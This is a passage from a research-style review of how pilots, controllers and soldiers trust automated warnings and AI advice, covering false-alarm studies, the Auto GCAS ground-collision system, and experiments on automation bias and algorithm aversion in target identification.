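Probability matching could also undo the benefit of a low threshold. In the example with a 1% base rate, 16% of alarms are true. A pilot who answered 16% of them would respond to about 15 of every 100 real threats, although the system had detected 95. With the stricter threshold, which catches 83% of threats and has 1% false alarms, about 46% of alarms would be true. The same pilot would then respond to about 38 of every 100 threats, even though the system detects fewer of them. These figures are only an illustration, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm that was true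 less than 25% of the time, and a pilot whose life is at stake would probably respond more often than a student.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that the experimenters had made hard to read. The students had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a button if the value went outside that range. The value went outside the range in 40 of the 80 trials.

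One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that signaled every failure. A third group's aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
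| Seconds to respond to a failure when the aid gave a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement when the aid was wrong | – | – | 35% | 5% |

As expected, students whose aid missed some failures kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, and they caught nearly all the failures it missed. They still responded to its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid.

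False alarms hurt performance more. Students who heard many of them took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to a true alarm than those with the perfect aid, and were slower than those with no aid. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in 1.3 seconds. The students who heard many false alarms also tracked the ball worse than the perfect-aid group while the aid was silent, although its silence was always correct. Despite this caution, they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

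An earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), suggested a reason. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had participants fly a simulated drone with alerts that were 100% or 60% reliable. As Dixon and colleagues describe the results, frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes to the gauges that the alarm monitored and away from their other work.

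False alarms may not always be worse than misses. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions alone may have caused part of the damage, since the students with false alarms heard 72 alarms and those with misses heard eight. People also notice a false alarm at once, while they may never learn of a miss. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) argues that the result may not apply where people can easily see the objects and the AI's mistakes. An earlier study of easy mistakes found that false alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts. The consequences may also matter, since a false alarm can delay a train but a miss can kill someone.

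### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers hear many false alarms, but the best field study found no sign that they ignored true ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar records around 495 alerts that two aircraft might get too close. The alerts came from five facilities, according to the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts or that the controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

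About 55% of the controllers' alerts were true, almost the same as the 56% for Dixon's false-alarm group, so the accuracy of the alarms can't explain why the students slowed down and the controllers didn't. A more likely explanation is that the controllers could see for themselves on a radar screen when two aircraft were converging, whereas the students had to do mental arithmetic to check an alarm. The field study offers some support for this. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers complied less with the alert and relied more on the system to warn them.

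Other figures suggest that controllers face even more useless alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports. But they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, which doesn't show whether controllers ignored an alert because it was a nuisance or because they had stopped paying attention to alerts.

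Fighter pilots are closer to the controllers in training and motivation, but like the students, they can't easily check an alarm. They can't see most missiles until late, if at all, and have no radar screen showing a missile's path minutes in advance. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a more serious risk in a fighter than the controllers' record suggests, particularly for warnings that no other instrument can confirm.

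### False warnings in combat aircraft

Little evidence from combat aircraft is public. The Pentagon classifies even the false-alarm rate it requires for hostile-fire warnings from the AN/AAR-47, a widely used missile warning system (DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing). The best-documented case of commanders withdrawing a warning system involved helicopters and small transport aircraft.

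In 2005, the Army sent its new Common Missile Warning System to the Middle East on 68 aircraft, 63 of them helicopters. According to DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System*, the Army stopped using it there because of its high false-alarm rate. The Army allowed crews to use it again after giving them more training, watched its performance closely and began work on better software. Between May and August, it assessed changes to reduce false alarms and adopted software tailored to current operations.

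The newer software covered a shorter list of threats, chosen for the wars the Army was then fighting. The RAF's board of inquiry had wanted something similar for Patriot, whose criteria covered missiles from around the world. In 2006, the testers judged the warning system effective for Iraq and Afghanistan, and by 2007 about 760 aircraft carried it. But DOT&E's report for 2007 found substantial limitations outside those conditions. The shorter list had made alarms more believable but reduced protection elsewhere, so crews moving to another war would have needed to know that the absence of an alarm was a less reliable sign of safety there.

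DOT&E reported that certain environments could significantly degrade the AN/AAR-47's ability to detect threats, and that the services needed to make sure crews clearly understood this. A pilot unaware of this weakness could misread the absence of a warning, much as Gettysburg's crew misread missing IFF replies.

For fighters, the clearest evidence comes from the F-35's development. Six cameras around the jet form its Distributed Aperture System, which is meant to spot missiles. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* reported in 2013 that the system had a high false-alarm rate when the jet or others in its formation released flares. The testers called the missile warning "ineffective" because the system could not tell flares from missiles. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* reported that high false-alarm rates continued in 2014. If pilots respond to a missile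 warning by releasing flares, the fault could trigger another false warning when they most need a reliable one. These reports are more than a decade old, and later software may well have corrected the fault.

In *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, the watchdog POGO, a persistent critic of the aircraft, wrote that pilots were turning off some sensor and computer inputs and using simpler displays. POGO blamed false targets, shaky images and too much information, so false alarms were only one possible reason. Hobbs and Li warn in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) that frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a system off. This risk also shaped the design of automatic ground-collision protection.

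In 2009, warning receivers on two Indonesian Su-30s warned that a hostile aircraft was targeting them. Ground radar showed no other fighter, so both jets returned to base, and technicians traced the warning to a combination of the jets' own electronics, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009). The two receivers agreed because both aircraft had the same fault, and only the ground radar provided an independent check.

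In February 2018, a Syrian missile shot down an Israeli F-16 whose warning systems had alerted the crew to the threat (Israel National News). The inquiry found that the two airmen had chosen to complete their mission and had not defended themselves sufficiently, according to Ynetnews' *Investigation finds pilots of downed F-16 failed to defend themselves*. A senior officer described tension between finishing the attack and facing the missiles (The Jerusalem Post, *IAF pilot error determined as cause of fighter jet crash*). The published findings mention no earlier false alarms that might have led the crew to distrust the warning, and a crew can believe a warning and still put the mission first.

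### Warnings in grades

A system can keep a low threshold without making every alarm equally urgent by grading its warnings. It might give a quiet caution when the evidence is weak and a loud alarm when it is strong. Such likelihood warnings would grade the system's certainty about a single event, whereas radar warning receivers already distinguish between different events, such as a radar searching and a radar guiding a missile.

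The earlier example shows how much this could help. At a 1% base rate, the detector that catches 95% of threats gives 590 alarms for every 10,000 signals. If it saved the loud alarm for signals that also passed the stricter threshold, it would give about 182 loud alarms, of which 46% would be true, and 408 cautions, of which 3% would be true. A loud alarm would be nearly three times as likely to be true as the single alarm was. But about 12 real threats would be marked only as cautions, and a pilot who had learned that 97% of cautions were false might ignore them.

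The experimental evidence on graded warnings is not encouraging. In a dissertation on alarms for conflicts between aircraft, Colcombe compared two-stage with three-stage alerts and found that the extra stage did not offset the harm a low alert threshold did to people's other tasks. Sounds also drew attention to the alarm and away from those tasks. A graded warning still interrupts the pilot, who must also interpret the grade.

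Warning grades would probably work better if each led to a different action. For example, the aircraft could release a flare automatically at the low threshold and sound the alarm only at the high one. The pilot would hear fewer false alarms, and the aircraft would still have some defence against a weakly detected missile. This wouldn't suit every threat, because flares run out, can give away the aircraft's position and do nothing against a radar-guided missile. A pilot also gives up too much by turning away to do so on a 3% chance of a missile, unless the aircraft has little else to lose.

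### What learned classifiers change

Machine learning could improve sensitivity, which is the only way to reduce false alarms without missing more threats. In the example with a 1% base rate, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1% while still detecting 95% of threats would raise the share of alarms that are true from 16% to half. A model that detects patterns in radar pulses too subtle for a hand-written library might achieve this.

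Learned classifiers also introduce a new kind of error. Many research models are designed as if every signal comes from a transmitter in their training data. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that such a model can confidently attribute a signal from an unknown transmitter to a known one. Radar settings that an enemy has saved for a war would also be missing from the training data. Older receivers can mismatch signals too, but engineers can inspect the stored limits that produced the match.

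Researchers therefore treat recognising a new transmitter as a separate task from identifying known ones, as in *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025). *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) adds a step in which the system registers the new transmitter so that it can recognise that transmitter next time. These papers mostly concern telling individual wireless devices apart, so their results provide little evidence about accuracy against military radars.

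An "unknown" label needs a threshold too. If the model uses the label too readily, the pilot sees many familiar radars marked as unknown, and if it uses it too rarely, new radars appear under the names of known ones. Engineers have trouble setting the threshold because they have no examples of the signals they haven't met. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* reviews earlier studies in which performance depended heavily on which transmitters the researchers chose to treat as known and unknown.

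Fast retraining leaves little time for testing. In 2014, the F-35's files for identifying radar signals went through three phases of laboratory work before flight tests that would run from March to October 2015. DOT&E warned in its 2014 report that cutting this process short would create significant risk for operational units. Project Overwatch's engineers retrained their model in minutes. To be 95% confident that a new version's false-alarm rate was below 1%, they would need it to handle about 300 independent harmless signals without a false alarm. They could replay that many recordings between sorties, but the result would hold only for signals like those they had recorded.

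## The automatic ground-collision system and fighter pilots' distrust of automation

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried software that takes control from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li point out, but psychologists have spent years studying how fighter pilots came to trust it. Pilots strongly resisted it at first. Their reasons matter for AI advice too, because distrust can keep pilots from using an aid that would have helped.

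### A recovery at the last moment

A pilot can fly an undamaged jet into the ground after blacking out in a hard turn, losing track of which way is up, or concentrating too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings were not enough: they were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a disoriented pilot might make the wrong manoeuvre.

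Auto GCAS combines satellite navigation with a stored digital map of the terrain around the jet and along its projected path, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it. The software uses the jet's flight path and performance to calculate whether there is still room to pull up. When that room has almost run out, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

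The designers ranked the system's purpose, avoiding collisions, below two other rules: first, do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, and second, do not interfere with the mission. To learn what pilots would count as interference, testers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system has to start a recovery late enough that pilots do not find it a nuisance but early enough to succeed. The researchers call this window the "nuisance budget".

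Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground instead of time. An example with invented numbers shows why time works better. Suppose pilots accept a recovery that starts up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. If a jet is descending at 125 metres per second and needs 335 metres to roll level and pull out, the system has to start the recovery between about 520 and 335 metres above the ground, a margin of nearly 190 metres. In a shallower dive, at 50 metres per second, the same height margin would start the recovery almost four seconds early, which the pilot would probably find annoying.

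Auto GCAS waits for stronger evidence than a missile warner does before it acts. It can wait partly because the ground stays where the map shows it, so the software can predict a collision with much more certainty than a missile warner can identify a bright spot as a missile.

The designers also had to allow for pilots turning the system off. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past. Suppose a system that triggered earlier would prevent 99.5% when left on, but would annoy one pilot in ten into turning it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, it would prevent only about 90% overall.

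### How pilots came to accept it

Work on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began in 1983 or earlier and met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017. The slides attribute the growth of trust in the system to extensive surveys and interviews with pilots, publicity, a transparent design and repeated redesign. They also cover the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, and raise the question of why there was reluctance to use automation.

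Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. These pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because they had seen it work reliably in tests and its recovery matched the one they had learned in training. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move together as a recovery approaches, and pilots said these helped them anticipate what the system would do.

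The researchers worried that pilots could use those marks to judge how close to the ground they can fly, and that pilots who believe the system will always help might fly more aggressively. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

Interviews with 15 people can't show how much each feature added to their trust, and these pilots had far more evidence than an ordinary squadron pilot would. In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.2%. Saab and Helsing have published no such record for Centaur's cues to fire, and building one would have been difficult with a new version every week.

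Other studies in the same programme looked beyond the technology. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) examined the engineers and the system's history, and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) examined the test pilots. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked trust to human factors, what pilots had learned about the system, and the situation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study, which covered the system's reputation and the stories pilots had heard about it.

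Stories matter because few pilots will ever need the system, so most learn about it from others. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the first widely reported save was of an F-16 over Syria, and the researchers hoped for more such coverage. In September 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to a head-up display video of the fourth confirmed save. The U.S. Air Force also recounts that a pilot saved by the system visited Edwards with his instructor at NASA's request. The meeting took place in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in a 2001 ground collision in a jet without the system.

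A video of a save is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often the system interferes when it shouldn't. A story about a mistake could be just as persuasive. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot said that one mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, though this is one person's untested prediction. After 1,670 successful recoveries, a single failure would barely change the estimated failure rate, so switching the system off would usually be an overreaction. Switching it off would be reasonable if the failure exposed a fault that was likely to recur, such as an error in the terrain map of the squadron's own training area.

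Hobbs and Li (2023) count 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the automatic ground-collision system, and Lockheed Martin gives the same figures. The F-22 has a version that works differently. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credits that version with saves in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts only the 2020 save. Counting saves takes judgment, because investigators can't rerun the flight without the system.

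Air forces now want the automatic ground-collision system on more of their aircraft. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation (自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026)). These decisions show that commanders value the system, but we can't tell from them how often pilots switch it off.

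### Aircrew choosing between a person and an AI

Professional identity is one possible explanation for pilots' resistance. Fighter pilots define themselves partly by their skill at flying and fighting, so they may resent a machine that does either, however well it works. If so, experienced pilots might prefer advice from a person even when an AI is equally accurate.

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, tested this preference with 37 French student military pilots (average age 24) and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators (average age 38). The scenario was close air support, which means attacking ground targets near friendly troops. In each trial, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied different satellite images of the supposed target. Both images matched the target's description, and the participant had five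 seconds to choose one.

Each source had a reliability label of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Every combination of labels appeared four times, so each participant made 64 choices.

| Stated reliability | Students choosing the controller | Experienced aircrew choosing the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| Controller higher | 76% | 89% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

The researchers had expected the older group to favour the AI. Instead, experienced aircrew clearly preferred the controller when both sources were labelled equally reliable, and the preference was as strong at 90% reliability as at 20%. The students leaned the same way, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if they had no preference. The difference between the groups was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that experienced aircrew prefer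 the controller, but only weak evidence that this preference grows with age or experience.

The experienced aircrew chose the AI 72% of the time when it was labelled more reliable than the human controller, compared with 63% for the students. But they followed the controller 89% of the time when the controller had the higher label, so they gave less weight to higher reliability in the AI than in a person.

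Marchand and colleagues go too far in concluding that automation bias was absent. The images did not show which source was right, so participants had no evidence that could help them catch a wrong recommendation. Participants also chose only between two advisers, never between an adviser and their own judgment.

The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes, 40 people from an air base chose an automated aid over a human one more often as the risk rose. In 2016, Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference among 126 students. Israeli military personnel have shown some aversion to algorithmic advice.

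In a survey published in the late 2010s, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that American controllers who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones for close air support. A wish to protect their identity as pilots can't explain this preference, because the controllers work on the ground. It also wasn't simply distrust of AI, because human crews fly such drones remotely.

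### Identity, evidence or blame

Pilots may have practical reasons to prefer a person. They may lack evidence that the AI is reliable, or expect to take the blame when it is wrong.

A lack of evidence about the drone could explain the French result, even if identity played no part. The experienced aircrew had taken part in real close air support missions, where controllers guide the aircraft, but had probably never worked with a drone like the one in the experiment. They therefore had more reason to believe a label of "70%" for the controller than for the drone. The students knew such missions mainly from theory, which would fit their weaker preference.

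Blame could have a similar effect. Suppose a pilot expects twice as much blame for hitting the wrong target on an AI's advice as on a controller's. The AI would have to make fewer than half as many mistakes before the pilot had reason to prefer it. If the controller is right 70% of the time, the AI would have to be right more than 85% of the time. Preferring the controller would make sense for the pilot personally, but it would lead to more strikes on the wrong target whenever the AI's accuracy was between 70% and 85%.

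The history of Auto GCAS fits both the evidence explanation and the identity explanation. Test pilots became much more accepting once they saw that the system did not interfere, which seems to favour the evidence explanation. The identity explanation also fits, because Auto GCAS acts only after a capable pilot would have pulled up and so hardly competes with a pilot's skill.

A later study of fighter pilots working with drones offers a little more support for the evidence explanation. Lyons told PsyPost, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that bad experiences with one drone did not appear to damage pilots' opinions of similar ones. If pilots judge each drone by its own behavior, they are responding to evidence, but they could still begin with a low opinion of all drones. Lyons also said that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

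People who speak publicly about the US Air Force's plans mostly treat trust as a matter of experience and training. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that the service has to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises with semi-autonomous drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Permissions that make clear when a pilot may act on the AI's advice could help resolve questions of blame.

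Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argued in 2022 that pilots might not fully trust drone wingmen unless developers involved operators early (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Early involvement could build trust by giving pilots evidence or a share in the design, so her advice fits either explanation. Kendall had made drone wingmen a priority as secretary, which gave him a reason to present distrust as something that practice would overcome.

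An experiment could separate the explanations by giving pilots a long record of advice from a person and from an AI, with feedback after every choice. The experimenters would then measure how much more accurate the AI had to be before pilots chose its advice half the time. If that margin disappeared as the record grew, pilots had lacked evidence. If it disappeared only when a commander accepted responsibility in advance for mistakes made on the AI's advice, fear of blame was the main reason.

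A margin that remained after both changes would suggest that identity is the cause, though it could also reflect a general preference for dealing with people. To tell these apart, experimenters could compare a task central to a fighter pilot's craft, such as choosing when to shoot, with an equally dangerous but less prestigious one, such as routing the jet around friendly artillery fire. If identity is the cause, the margin should be larger for choosing when to shoot.

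The remedy would depend on why pilots distrusted the AI. A squadron that lacked evidence would need test results and practice with the AI, while one that feared blame would need clearer rules about responsibility. Neither remedy would do much for pilots who felt that the AI was taking over their job.

### Avoiding the ground and deciding whom to shoot

Pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS is weak evidence of how well they would handle AI advice on using lethal force. A pilot only has to leave Auto GCAS switched on, since it needs no decision during the dive and works even if the pilot is unconscious. A pilot using an AI that identifies aircraft has to judge each identification as it arrives, often while busy with other tasks. Studies of Auto GCAS can therefore show whether pilots tolerate automation, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

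The ground-collision system's last-moment threshold also has no real equivalent in a decision to fire. In a steep dive, any capable pilot would have pulled up by a certain height, so the software can wait until the pilot has plainly failed to act. A pilot who hasn't fired at an unknown contact, however, may be holding fire for good reason. Delaying the AI's advice until the last moment would also leave the pilot no time to check it.

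The ground-collision system also doesn't have to contend with deception. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based systems often improve reliability in predictable settings and perform poorly in novel ones. Terrain is about as predictable as a military setting can be, whereas an enemy has every reason to present signals the AI has never encountered.

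Pilots also learn much sooner whether Auto GCAS worked than whether an AI identified an aircraft correctly. The jet either clears the ground or doesn't, and the head-up display recording shows what happened. After a missile shot beyond visual range, the pilot may not learn for hours, if ever, whether the identification was right. It would be hard to build an identification AI's reputation on combat results, as Auto GCAS's was built on its saves, so pilots would have to rely more on exercises, where instructors know what every aircraft is.

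The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary recovery might spoil an attack, but the pilot can override it, whereas an unnecessary shot can kill the crew of another aircraft.

The closest equivalent to Auto GCAS in air combat would be an AI that warned pilots only when they prepared to fire at a contact that might be friendly. It would interrupt rarely, and losing a shot to a mistaken warning would be less serious than killing an ally. Designers could adapt the method behind the nuisance budget by measuring in a simulator how many warnings pilots would tolerate before switching the system off. Unlike Auto GCAS, however, the system could give an enemy the first shot if a pilot held fire because of a mistaken warning.

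## Experiments with algorithmic advice on identifying targets

People sometimes accept an algorithm's advice about a target when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Researchers call the second error algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when people have evidence that the algorithm's is better. In three recent experiments, members of the public, American cadets and Israeli military personnel received such advice. Young members of the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets did, while the Israelis were more reluctant to act on information from an algorithm than from a person. Neither error was the more common one in all three experiments, partly because the researchers measured different things.

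### Nine thousand people sorting aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more, where these features were partly or wholly hidden.

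Participants always gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed their answers depended on their background in AI, measured by an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand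 it.

The curve is uncertain at high scores. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the index and nobody scored above 0.9, but the 16% is the value the published coefficients give for a score of 1. At 0.9 the curve gives about 19%, close to the figure for complete novices. The raw averages also fall after the middle of the scale, so the bend is probably real, but the fitted curve overstates how far the best-informed people differed from everyone else.

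A change of answer can also be a correction. The 25% includes such changes, so a lower rate could mean that experts ignored good advice. An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring good judgment. It covers participants who had done badly during practice and counts only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

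More skilled participants sensibly relied less on AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers after the advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants as a whole had no general preference for machines or people. They changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they changed them more often for the AI than for the human.

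The experiment's main weakness as evidence about pilots is that most participants could barely do the task. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. The pictures were clear and there was no time limit. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, so the participants' reliance on it is weak evidence of how much people who can identify aircraft would rely on it.

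### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

The researchers counted commission errors, in which participants followed wrong AI advice, only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes toward it, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

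The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public sample to the adviser's stated record. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, and whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The public sample responded to neither distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

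The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was correct, regardless of the adviser's stated record, so an adviser described as well-tested was wrong about as often as an untested one. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, which suggests that a briefing on an AI's test results could influence how much pilots rely on it. But the briefing would influence them just as much if the results were out of date.

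It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Participants' background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, so the analysis does not support the idea that knowing about AI was the reason. Participants' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict it either. Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust score, 0.61 and 0.59, but relied on wrong advice at very different rates.

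Skill may explain some of the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the matched public sample. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice pictures are only a rough measure of ability. The public sample had also taken the test three years earlier and came from nine countries, so the groups differed in more than military training.

### How much good advice the cadets rejected

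Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and followed wrong advice in 3.9%, while the public did so in 45.1% and 9.0%. By this measure, aversion seems to be a much bigger problem than automation bias.

The count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet did not reject the AI's advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The researchers' total is 516, so it appears to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same advice and kept the answer would count as averse.

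By a rough estimate, cadets accepted about half of the AI's useful corrections, assuming that the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds and that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. Under those assumptions, cadets received correct advice 258 times, when about 199 of their first answers were already right and 59 were wrong. They kept their answer in 229 of those rounds and changed it in 29, so they rejected about 30 useful corrections.

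On that estimate, the cadets rejected useful advice about 30 times and followed wrong advice 20 times, so the two errors were much closer in number than 229 and 20. The estimate depends heavily on how accurate the cadets' first answers were. If 85% were right, the cadets would have rejected only about 10 corrections, and following wrong advice would have been the more common error.

### Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting aid

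The participants in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) had more relevant experience. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, conducted the research with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

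*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve a strike rather than recognise an aircraft. Information about the target came from either an AI or human intelligence officers. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on the officers' information, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The difference between the two sources disappeared when the information about the target was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

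Shereshevsky gives the direction of the gap but not its size, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is still important evidence against an assumption he says legal and ethical scholars often make, that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends.

Preferring an officer's advice to an AI's can be sensible, because a participant may reasonably believe that the officer has checked something the software can't, such as whether a family has moved back into a building.

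People can also prefer human advice and still rely heavily on an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approve 70% of strikes recommended by officers and 60% of those recommended by the AI. They prefer the officers' advice, but if they approve the AI's wrong recommendations as readily as its right ones, they still accept 60% of its mistakes. Comparing approval rates between the two sources would not reveal how often participants accept the AI's mistakes.

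Reports from the war in Gaza seem to conflict with the Israeli experiment. According to a passage from the paper that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, operators reportedly approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues argue that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, because an operator who distrusts the software may still approve its targets quickly if ordered to treat its confidence score as sufficient.

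### Stakes, skill and the order of events

The consequences of a wrong answer may explain much of the difference between the experiments. In the aircraft tests, a wrong answer harmed nobody, even in the imagined scenario. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to kill people, and their reluctance grew with the number of civilians at risk. Experienced French aircrew choosing targets near friendly troops also preferred a human adviser to an equally reliable AI.

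High stakes would not necessarily make a fighter pilot reluctant to follow an AI's advice. Someone deciding on a planned strike can usually refuse a recommendation safely, then ask for more information or wait a day. A pilot who refuses a correct "hostile" label may come under fire within a minute. Danger to civilians is a reason to doubt a recommendation to shoot, but people who are in danger themselves also have a reason to accept it, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

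People also need advice less when they can see the answer for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI inputs had no detectable effect on people's decisions. The researchers thought participants were confident enough in their own senses to do without the AI, but warned against concluding that such systems would have no effect in real operations. Pilots can't rely on their own sight in this way when targets are beyond visual range.

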